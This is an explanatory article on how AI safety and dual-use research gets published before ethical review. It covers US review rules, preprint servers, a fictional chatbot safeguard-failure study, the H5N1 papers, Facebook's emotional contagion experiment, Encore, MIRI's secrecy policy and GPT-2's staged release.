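# Publishing before ethical review in AI safety research: how it happens and how institutions have responded

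## What gets reviewed, when, and why AI findings often appear first

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause harm, by accident or through misuse, and how to prevent it. The research itself can do harm if researchers experiment on people who never agreed to take part, or publish a flaw that attackers can use before the developer has fixed it. In medicine, a committee from outside the research team considers such risks before a study begins. AI safety researchers often put their findings online within days and hear from an outside ethics reviewer weeks or months later, if at all.

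The people who wrote the rules for ethical review had patients and volunteers in mind, and they relied on journals to reject work that had skipped it. A team testing a chatbot usually has no patients and doesn't need a journal to reach its readers, which largely explains why AI findings often appear before review.

### Ethics review, publication review and peer review

Three procedures go by the name of review, and a study can pass one of them without ever meeting the other two.

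In an ethics review, people outside the research team examine whether a study may go ahead and on what conditions. At a university or hospital, this is the job of an ethics board, usually called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in much of Europe. The board reads the team's plan for recruiting participants, informing them and protecting their data. It can catch a missing consent form or a careless way of storing medical records, but it cannot assess results that do not exist yet.

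The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) describes ethics boards that traditionally evaluate a project once, before it starts, and look only at its methods. The British study drew on existing literature, workshops with 42 people and eight interviews. It lists AI projects that passed an institution's ethics review but still caused controversy, including image recognition software whose makers claimed it could identify homosexuality or criminality. A board that reviews only methods can find nothing wrong with how a team obtained its photographs, yet have no authority to consider whether the software should be built.

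Publication review is a decision on whether, when and in how much detail to release a finding that others could use to do harm. It deals with information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. A reviewer might approve publishing the general result that a chatbot's safeguards fail but withhold the exact wording that makes them fail. Publication review does nothing for participants whom the study has already deceived or hurt. It is also in tension with the medical tradition, in which researchers have a duty to make all their results public, including negative ones. Often, only the research team or its employer carries out the review.

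Even in biology, where scientists have long worried about dual-use research (research that can be used for both good and harm), there is little evidence about what is made public. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened about 52,000 manuscripts from bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before any journal has accepted them. They describe their study as the first systematic analysis of worrying dual-use content on open servers of this kind.

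In peer review, other researchers assess a paper for a journal or conference, mainly for its scientific quality. Reviewers can catch a weak control group or an overstated conclusion. They may also notice an ethical problem, and AI conferences have given them ways to flag one since 2020, but by then the study is over. At the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), reviewers assess ethics mainly to give authors feedback for improving the paper. The journal reserves rejection on ethical grounds for rare situations.

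### The intended order

Medical studies follow a fixed sequence in which an ethics board approves the plan, the researchers carry out the study, and a journal checks for that approval before publishing the results. The best-known source of this sequence is the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of principles for medical research that the World Medical Association, an international body of physicians, adopted in 1964. The 1975 revision added a reference to independent ethics committees, according to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*.

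Paragraph 23 of the current *Declaration of Helsinki* (World Medical Association, 2024) requires researchers to submit their protocol to a committee for approval "before the research begins". The committee has the right to monitor the study, withdraw its approval and suspend the work. Under paragraph 36, reports of research that departs from the Declaration's principles "should not be accepted for publication". That paragraph places ethical obligations on editors and publishers as well as researchers, so a journal that publishes such a report is also at fault.

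Journals apply this clause by asking authors for documents. Many follow the standard set by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Protection of Research Participants*, authors should seek approval from an independent body and be ready to produce the documents if an editor asks. If anyone doubts that a study complied with the Declaration, the authors must explain their approach and show that the independent body explicitly approved the doubtful part. Editors may still judge the conduct of the research for themselves. The publisher PLOS has a stricter rule in *Human Subjects Research*, which requires authors to submit the approval document with the paper.

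A refusal to publish comes after the study, so it cannot protect the people who took part in it. Newson and Lipworth (2015), in *Why should ethics approval be required prior to publication*, regard this as the strongest objection to journals requiring ethics approval. An editor who rejects a paper may only be keeping the journal from being complicit, while the participants' effort is wasted. They answer that the rule deters, because researchers who expect a refusal will seek approval before starting their next study. They discuss a case, adapted from a real one, in which a team ran a promising health project in a disadvantaged community and never applied for approval. The team had not thought it was "the type of thing that needed it".

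The journals' rule deters researchers from skipping ethical approval only if they need to publish in a journal. Medical researchers whose careers depend on journal articles have a strong reason to get approval first, but AI researchers have much less reason because they can generally reach the whole field without a journal. The rule is also weak where no appropriate body exists to review the research. The Committee on Publication Ethics code, as quoted by Newson and Lipworth, says editors should seek assurance that such a body approved the research, "where one exists".

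### Why much AI research falls outside this order

In the United States, ethics boards draw their legal power from a federal regulation on research with people, called the Common Rule because many agencies have adopted the same text. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes a version as *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board can approve a study, require changes or forbid it. If a federal agency supports the study and no exemption or waiver applies, the work may not begin until the institution has certified the board's approval.

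These are strong powers over a limited territory. The rule applies to research with human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator does one of two things in the course of research:

- obtains information or biological samples by intervening in the person's life or surroundings, or by interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses them;
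- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or biological samples that the investigator can readily trace to the person.

A team that sends ten thousand prompts to a chatbot and scores the replies is doing research under the regulation, which counts testing and evaluation that aim at generalizable knowledge. But a chatbot is not a living individual, so the study has no human subject and the board has nothing to approve. If the same team pays 200 volunteers to talk to the chatbot and records how their opinions change, the volunteers are subjects. The regulation exempts research that only reuses identifiable information from public sources, whatever people expected when they posted it. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a significant amount of AI research uses public or repurposed datasets.

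Even when a study does have human subjects, the board is not supposed to weigh every risk. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), it must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits they may receive and to the importance of the knowledge the study may yield. But it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example, which suggests a sensible purpose of keeping boards from blocking studies because their members dislike where the results might lead.

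When reviewing an AI safety study, a board that follows the regulation closely counts the value of new knowledge in the study's favour but ignores the damage someone could later do with it. If the study describes a new way around a chatbot's safeguards, the board will leave aside the obvious concern that people could misuse it.

People who are not a study's subjects but are harmed by it have only slightly better protection. According to HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, federal rules require reports of unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", and contain little else on harm to outsiders. Boards commonly consider such harm anyway, though this helps only with studies that reach a board.

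Many AI safety studies never go through ethical review, because of who pays for them and who employs the researchers. American universities generally require approval for all research with human subjects, as Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) explain in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*. Elsewhere, researchers may have no board, or may be free to decide whether to consult one. A company that pays for its own AI research is outside the Common Rule unless a federal agency regulates the work for some other reason. Companies and independent research groups often have no board. The Common Rule allows an institution to rely on another organisation's board, so a small group could look for one, but it is not required to.

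Some companies have set up their own ethics committees. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that corporate AI laboratories tend to have more resources for ethics review than universities do, but are less transparent about it. Many company committees keep their procedures and decisions private and bind external experts with strict non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders can't tell how careful a review was.

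Sri Ramulu and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, report that boards may also lack the technical knowledge to judge how researchers disclose a security flaw, or may decline to examine the disclosure because the work has no human subjects. Universities and health bodies have since tried to widen what their boards examine. Under the ordinary rules, however, a researcher who finds a flaw can ask the board for advice and get none.

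### Publication before peer review

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before peer review. AI researchers mostly post theirs on arXiv, a free server that began with physics and now covers many sciences. It received 5,487 AI papers in 2015 and more than 34,000 in 2020, according to Stanford University AI Index figures cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute.

Speed is a large part of the server's appeal. Under its *Submission Guidelines*, a paper submitted by 14:00 US Eastern time generally becomes public at 20:00, subject to the announcement schedule. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees first check that the paper is on topic, original, substantive, scholarly in form and professional in language, and they can decline it. Authors also accept a code of conduct that includes a general duty to respect the ethical standards of their field. Neither the guidelines nor the moderation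 policy requires authors to show an ethics board's approval or explain why the study needed none. The policy's examples of grounds for declining a paper do not include potential misuse of the results, although moderators have wide discretion.

arXiv does punish some kinds of misconduct. In May 2026, it announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI-generated text (TechSpot, 2026). The bans address sloppy writing and do not depend on the ethics of the underlying study.

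Posting is also almost irreversible. Authors grant an irrevocable licence, and an announced paper becomes part of the permanent record. The server's operators consider removing a paper only when the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence. They may withdraw a paper that violates the server's policies, but readers may already have made copies.

A preprint server can do more than this without becoming slow. Staff at the health research server medRxiv look for details of approval or exemption by an independent ethics body before a manuscript goes online. Volunteer clinicians and other health professionals then consider whether posting it could harm the public. medRxiv (2022) reports that the whole process typically takes two to four days. The ethics approval check would achieve less on an AI server, because researchers studying a chatbot could truthfully answer that no board had jurisdiction.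 The public harm check would carry over better, because it does not depend on who took part in the study.

*Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science*, an article in the trade magazine Laboratory Equipment, summarises a stricter arrangement for biology suggested by two University of Oxford researchers. If one preprint server flagged a paper as potentially dangerous, the others could agree not to post it until it had passed traditional peer review. Researchers could still release the finding through a blog post, social media thread, livestream or model without a moderator's consent. The date that matters is therefore the first public release, when outsiders can first read the finding in any form.

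### A chatbot study, date by date

A fictional case shows how these rules combine. Four researchers, two at an American university and two at a small independent group, suspect that commercial chatbots stop following their safety rules in very long conversations. They plan to test this with automated messages and no human participants, and to publish the results as a preprint and then at a conference.

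| Date in 2026 | What the team or others do | Review at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | The university researchers describe the plan to their ethics board. | On 20 January the board's office replies that the study has no human subjects and needs no approval. |
| 2 February to 27 March | The team runs its tests and finds the flaw in four of five chatbots. | None |
| 14 April, 13:00 | The team submits a preprint that includes working examples. | Moderators check its topic and scholarly form. |
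| 14 April, 20:00 | The preprint goes online. This is the first public release. | None |
| 7 May | The team submits the paper to a conference. | The authors fill in an ethics checklist about their own work. |
| 1 June | Three peer reviewers receive the paper, and one later flags an ethical concern. | Peer review, mainly of scientific quality |
| 3 July | An ethics reviewer reports that the examples amount to instructions and that the companies had no warning. | First outside ethics analysis |
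| 24 September | The conference accepts the paper on condition that the authors remove the examples. | A binding decision on the conference version |

The first outside ethics analysis came 80 days after the first public release. Nobody broke a rule. The researchers went to their review board, and the board's office answered correctly under the Common Rule. But no institution was responsible for reviewing the paper before publication. The time for that review was the two weeks before 14 April, when someone could have asked whether the companies knew about the flaw and whether the paper needed its examples.

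The code of ethics of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, covers a submitted paper's social impact as well as harm during the research, so the conference could consider effects that the board could not. But the April text is still online in September, and anyone who wanted the examples has had more than five months to copy them.

The 80-day figure is illustrative and depends on the team's choices. The interval would have been longer if the researchers had announced the flaw on social media in March. If they had waited for the conference's decision before posting anything, the ethics analysis would have come first. If no peer reviewer had flagged a concern, there might have been no outside ethics analysis.

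### Four ways in which review fails

Review fails in four ways, and each calls for a different repair. They can occur together in a single study.

Sometimes nobody outside the team reviewed the ethics of the study or of its release, perhaps because the organisation had no review board, or because no rule required a review and nobody thought to ask for one. The clearest example is an independent group that tests a model and posts the result the same evening. Such a group needs access to a reviewer.

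In other cases a reviewer exists but the question is outside their scope, as happened to the fictional team in January. Solving this requires changing what the board may consider or giving the question to another body. A second board with the same scope would have given the same answer.

A reviewer may also ask the right question but have no power to enforce the answer. A company can set up an ethics panel, listen to it and release the finding against its recommendation. Even binding decisions may apply only within one institution, as when a conference controls its own proceedings but not the preprint. Fixing this usually requires giving someone the authority to stop the study or the release.

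Finally, review comes too late to protect participants if it happens after the experiment, and too late to contain an information hazard if it happens after the first public release. Even if the ethics reviewer's report of 3 July is entirely right and the conference enforces all of it, the copies people downloaded in April can't be retrieved.

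## 2011 to 2015: Bird flu, Facebook and censorship studies reviewed after the work was done

Influenza researchers, social scientists and network engineers all faced the problem of late ethical review before AI safety researchers did. In late 2011, a US advisory board had to decide how much of two finished bird flu papers should be published. In 2014, a journal published an experiment on Facebook users and expressed concern about it a month later. In 2015, a networking conference accepted a study of internet censorship but printed its objections on the paper's first page.

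### The bird flu papers

By 2011, two laboratories had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one study at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Before these studies, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals.

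The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund the research. Government inspectors visited the laboratories, which worked under strict containment. But the United States had no specific guidelines for weighing the risks and benefits of such influenza experiments before they began.

The press first reported on Fouchier's work in September 2011, before NIH asked for advice, according to Tiki-Toki's *H5N1*, an unofficial timeline. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in October. NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse. The board could recommend changes to a paper but could not block one.

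In December, the board recommended that the journals publish the papers without certain details. Its members thought health officials needed to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but feared that the full methods would let someone else make such a virus. In February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting and clarified several points. They then revised both papers.

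The board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision.

The two sides disagreed about what Fouchier's virus could do. The majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper gave an attacker little immediate help. The minority, reading the same manuscript, thought the modified virus appeared as pathogenic as the strain it came from.

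They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the mutations to help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds and mammals. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that officials who watched for the laboratory mutations could miss other dangerous ones. They added that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

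Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that Kawaoka believed the board had come to better understand the public health value of the work. The board had new data and different manuscripts in March, so its reversal doesn't prove that the December advice was a mistake. The US health secretary accepted the March recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

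### Why a finished manuscript leaves poor choices

By the time the board first read the papers, the teams had already made the viruses, and the editors and peer reviewers knew how. Publishing the papers in full would give the methods to anyone who wanted them, but withholding the papers entirely would deprive health officials of a warning and do nothing about the viruses in the laboratories.

Redaction could work as a compromise only if someone could pass the missing details to the people who needed them, and nobody had a system for doing so. The government would have had to decide which researchers and officials, many of them abroad, qualified to receive the details, and resolve a number of legal questions. Board members also worried that other countries, some of which had H5N1 circulating within their borders, would see the United States as withholding useful health information and would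 cooperate less.

Before an experiment begins, a reviewer can ask for a different one. The minority found Kawaoka's paper less alarming because his team had worked with less virulent strains. A reviewer could have suggested something similar to Fouchier at the planning stage, but by late 2011 only the text could still change. Review also has to continue after the work begins, because an experiment that looks harmless in the plan can still produce a dangerous virus.

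The board wanted researchers and officials to identify misuse risks early, and thought the worst time to start was after a manuscript was finished.

### US policy moves review towards funding

The government released a new policy on 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting. It required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Later governments kept reviewing projects through their funding, but repeatedly changed which projects were covered.

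| Date | US measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First policy on dual-use life sciences research | Agencies review current and proposed projects on listed pathogens and toxins. |
| 2014 | Policy for research institutions | Universities and other recipients of funding share the task of review. |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Departments develop a separate review for work on these pathogens. |
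| May 2024 | A single policy to replace the earlier three | More studies need special review. |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | The president suspends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and orders a new policy. |
| July 2026 | New policy to replace the 2024 one | The government bans funding for the most dangerous work and creates one national body to review borderline proposals. |

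Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the 2024 rules covered more experiments than before but fewer than an earlier proposal would have. The 2025 order then set deadlines for stricter rules. In September 2025, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason that the delay was "very disappointing".

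*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if significant harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a biological agent easier to transmit and changing which species it can infect. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against such work, welcomes the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and thinks it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

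For a proposal near the line, review now starts before the researcher applies for money:

1. The lead researcher declares in writing whether the project could count as dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it could, the researcher and a review group of at least five experts at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding the project, they add a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the banned category.
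4. An independent national body examines these documents and sends the agency a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.

The institution must check a funded project at least once a year. Researchers whose work may have entered the banned category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The national body may audit up to a quarter of negative declarations each year to discourage false ones.

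The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) argues that the categories are too broad and will hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer would rather put money into safe facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some supporters of tighter rules find the wording vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

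In late 2026 it was still unclear how the policy would work in practice. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the national body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to form their review groups. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research that the agency had flagged as potentially dangerous stayed on hold until NIH had its own requirements in place. A 17 November summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026) described the July policy but mentioned no agency guidance.

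### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw in their News Feed, the stream of posts from friends and others. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. The researchers wanted to know whether people pick up emotions from what they read online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported that they do.

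The effect was tiny. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and they used slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones.

Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and his two co-authors came to the project through Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board decided that the study fell outside its programme for protecting research participants because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The Common Rule did not cover Facebook's privately funded research either. So no ethics board examined the experiment, even though researchers had deliberately changed what living people saw.

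The journal *PNAS* received the paper on 23 October 2013, approved it on 25 March 2014 and published it on 2 June. According to the "Emotional Contagion" section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, researchers and journalists soon attacked the study because participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and nobody outside the project had given it a meaningful ethics review.

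*PNAS* responded on 3 July with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. The editors noted questions about informed consent and users' opportunity to opt out, and urged sensitivity and vigilance about privacy in such research. They did not retract the paper. The notice appeared 31 days after publication and about two and a half years after the experiment, when users could no longer opt out.

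The study has a reasonable defence. Facebook already used software to choose which posts people saw, and it could have run the same test for commercial reasons without telling anyone. Publishing the results let outsiders learn how the feed affected people, which mattered to hundreds of millions of users. If companies face outrage only for the experiments they publish, they have a reason to stop publishing. The small effect also suggests that the typical participant suffered little harm.

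The last argument is weaker than it looks. An average across hundreds of thousands of people can hide a larger effect on a few, including people who were already depressed, and nobody knew the size of the effect before the experiment. That companies run many experiments without consent isn't a good reason to do the same in academic research.

Asking users for consent might have spoiled the Facebook experiment's result by telling them what to expect. US ethics boards can waive the consent requirement before a study begins, and a board might have approved this experiment without consent, perhaps with a notice to participants afterwards. The lack of consent is easier to defend for that reason, but the researchers also had less excuse for proceeding without review.

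In October 2014, Facebook announced that research proposals dealing with deeply personal matters such as emotions, or focusing on particular groups of people, would get extra internal review before the research began. The company set up a panel of senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams to do these reviews.

### The Encore censorship study

Encore was a tool for finding out which websites governments block. Website owners who volunteered to help added one line of code to a page. When someone visited the page, the code made their browser invisibly try to load something from another site and report whether it had succeeded. Burnett and Feamster (2015) explained in *Encore* that, unlike earlier tools, the tool did not rely on finding volunteers in censored countries and persuading them to install software.

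The visitors didn't know they were taking part. Someone in a repressive country could appear to have requested a banned page, and the authorities might record their device's address. After talking to others about this risk, the team narrowed its tests to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, according to Bit by Bit's *Encore*. Ordinary web pages often trigger requests to those sites, so one more request was less likely to attract attention.

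By January 2015, the researchers had collected seven months of measurements. Narayanan and Zevenbergen report in *No Encore for Encore?* that at least 17 volunteers installed the code on their sites. The code gathered results from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including at least 1,000 measurements from China and more than 100 from Iran.

The researchers submitted the paper to SIGCOMM 2015, a leading conference on computer networking. After a heated debate, the programme committee, which selects the papers, accepted it. The committee also placed a signed statement above the abstract, which it had never done before. The statement praised the technical work but did not endorse the technique or the experiments. The committee wanted future guidelines to rule out experiments that expose users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm" without their informed consent.

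Committee members raised three main objections in their public review of the paper. They thought the requests that Encore made browsers send to other sites did not reflect what the user intended, whereas those made by advertising trackers at least notionally did. They feared that users in countries without due process could be punished. They also believed that most people living under censorship would refuse to take part if asked.

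Under SIGCOMM's rules, the committee would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not consulted their ethics boards, or if the boards had found the research unethical. The authors had consulted them, and the boards "did not flag the research as unethical", which is weaker than approving it. Narayanan and Zevenbergen concluded that Encore did not meet the standard definition of human-subjects research. If the boards took the same view, the committee was relying on reviewers who had no authority over the question that worried it.

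Narayanan and Zevenbergen judged Encore more favourably than the committee did. They found that it had significant benefits and broke no US law, though it may have broken laws elsewhere. They thought the team could reduce the potential harms and should have been more open with users.

They also examined the growing use of programme committees as ethics reviewers. Committee members understand the technology better than most ethics boards do. But the committees rarely include an ethicist, and they disband after each conference, so the next committee may apply different standards. Researchers who cannot predict a committee's decision may also abandon acceptable projects.

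### The Menlo Report

The SIGCOMM committee blamed the controversy largely on the lack of widely accepted guidelines for experiments that measure censorship. However, the US Department of Homeland Security had published more general guidance in 2012, the Menlo Report, to adapt the ethics of medical and behavioural research to computing and network engineering.

The Menlo Report started from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission wrote in 1979. Belmont has three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, usually by asking for consent. Beneficence means reducing possible harms and increasing possible benefits, and justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The Menlo Report added respect for law and the public interest, which covers obeying the law, being open about methods and accepting responsibility for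 the results.

Researchers who follow the report begin by identifying everyone their work could affect. This helps with studies like Encore because it covers people who would not count as human subjects under the federal rules. But it is very difficult at Encore's scale, because any internet user could come across the code and the consequences of requesting a blocked page differ by country. Network engineers also tend to see a larger reach as an achievement, whereas medical researchers try to recruit no more participants than they need.

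The report was advisory, so research teams could ignore it. It gained more influence later, when security conferences began using it to judge papers.

### What each reform fixed and left open

The US rules for biology did the most to move review ahead of the work. A reviewer can now question a federally funded virus experiment before it begins, and the government can refuse to pay for it. But researchers still make the first decision about whether a project is risky, and they have an obvious interest in declaring it harmless. Institutions that receive no federal money only have to consider the government's advice, and officials acknowledge that a complete ban would need new legislation. The policy also leaves publication review largely to the journals. Editors "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts, so a surprising result could put them in much the same position as *Science*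 and *Nature* in 2011.

Facebook's panel could stop an experiment before it reached any users, which *PNAS* could not. But the panel members worked for the company whose research they were judging, and users had no way to check their decisions. A university could also still decide, as Cornell had, that its researchers' work with a company's experiment was outside its ethics board's remit.

SIGCOMM's statement made the objections to Encore hard for later researchers to miss. Nick Feamster, one of Encore's two creators, co-wrote *Ethical Concerns for Censorship Measurement* (2015) for an ethics workshop at the same conference. SIGCOMM's statement did not affect the data the team had already collected, and future committees would still see studies only after they were finished.

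The 2026 biology policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. A team can therefore build an AI model that designs new biological agents, but the rules apply if a researcher proposes to make one. The White House science office is to convene agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

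## 2018 to 2021: AI developers write their own rules on what to publish

In 2018, AI had no counterpart to the US biosecurity board that read the bird flu papers. The leading AI companies relied mostly on private money, so governments could not steer their research by attaching conditions to grants. A developer worried about one of its findings had to decide for itself what to do. Two organisations put their approaches in writing that year. OpenAI published most of its research and expected to publish less in future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its new results secret.

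### OpenAI's Charter and MIRI's nondisclosure policy

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, released its Charter in April 2018, a short statement of how it intended to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Only one sentence concerns publication. In it, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

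This sentence is more a forecast than a rule. The Charter does not name a person or committee to decide what OpenAI withholds, set a test for the decision or give outsiders a part in it, so the choice stayed with OpenAI. Nobody could use the sentence to show that OpenAI had broken a promise by publishing or withholding a particular finding.

According to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), its board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 that can delay the release of a major model until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI did not mention research papers when describing this power.

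MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that was then working on the theory of how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intend. In November 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018), who led the institute, wrote in *2018 update our new research directions* that most results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually base that decision on a specific benefit to safety, but Soares did not say who would make it. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described the policy as covering its research overall.

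Soares worried that a theory for making AI safer might also make it more powerful, and that nobody could tell in advance whether it would. He gave interval arithmetic and probability theory as examples. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, yet it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic, but that publishing them might speed up the systems MIRI feared if they resembled probability theory. He thought it could take a very long time to find out which they resembled, and favoured delaying publication.

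He also had a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and assess its dangers only if MIRI wanted to release it. This order makes sense for theoretical work, where the main danger comes from spreading the result.

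Soares expected the policy to reduce feedback from outside scientists and make it harder for MIRI to attract staff and donors. He also thought other researchers might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research behind the policy had largely failed, and by the time of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it was turning towards policy work and public outreach. Because the research stayed private, outsiders can't tell whether secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading or only hid ideas that did not work.

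### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI acted on its Charter ten months after publishing it. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible prose. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the laboratory would withhold the full model and release one less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI also withheld the training data and code. In May it adopted staged release, which means releasing a model, dataset or method in steps, or in full only to approved users. Developers later used the same approach for dangerous biological findings.

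| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Published a technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners; released a large set of sample outputs |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the release and a model agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
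| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Released the full model with its code, ending the process |

(OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million. The table uses its later figures.)

OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It knew that other laboratories could build their own version, but believed that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the implications. OpenAI quoted its Charter's sentence on publishing less, called the decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

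Eleven people commented on drafts of the announcement, including the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Rebecca Crootof. OpenAI therefore had some outside advice before the first public release, more than the fictional chatbot team in the first section had. But these comments were much less than an ethics review, and none of the outsiders could overrule OpenAI.

By August, researchers at four universities and institutes were studying the unreleased model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* described early results from other work at Cornell University. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the best machine-written samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI said these and similar results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

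OpenAI released the full model three months later. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* cited as one reason a new Cornell result, in which readers scored the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version's at 6.72. Releasing the full model therefore added little risk beyond what was already public. Staged release made that comparison possible, but it also lets a developer justify each small step by comparing it with the one before, even if the steps add up to a large change.

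OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of misuse. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that someone could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

The lack of recorded misuse is weak evidence, because misuse on a modest scale could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI partly acknowledged this when it wrote that it could not be aware of all threats. Its own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. If a detector were right 95% of the time about both human and machine writing, and a website used it to check 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, it would flag about 95 of those 100 but also about 495 articles written by people.

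### Caution or publicity

Many AI researchers were unimpressed by OpenAI's restraint. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping the model, spreading fear and obstructing efforts to reproduce the work. Newspapers ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, a stronger claim than any in OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI certainly wanted attention, since it hoped the decision would start a debate about publication in AI. The publicity therefore doesn't show that its stated fears were insincere. The harmless outcome doesn't show this either, because OpenAI would have ended up releasing the model whether it had exaggerated the danger or had sensibly waited and found little.

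A stronger complaint was that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims. In February, readers had to judge the full model from samples that OpenAI admitted it had chosen by hand. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics. In May it released roughly 250,000 outputs for each model and setting, so anyone could see how the full model usually wrote. The partners could also run the full model, though OpenAI had picked those partners.

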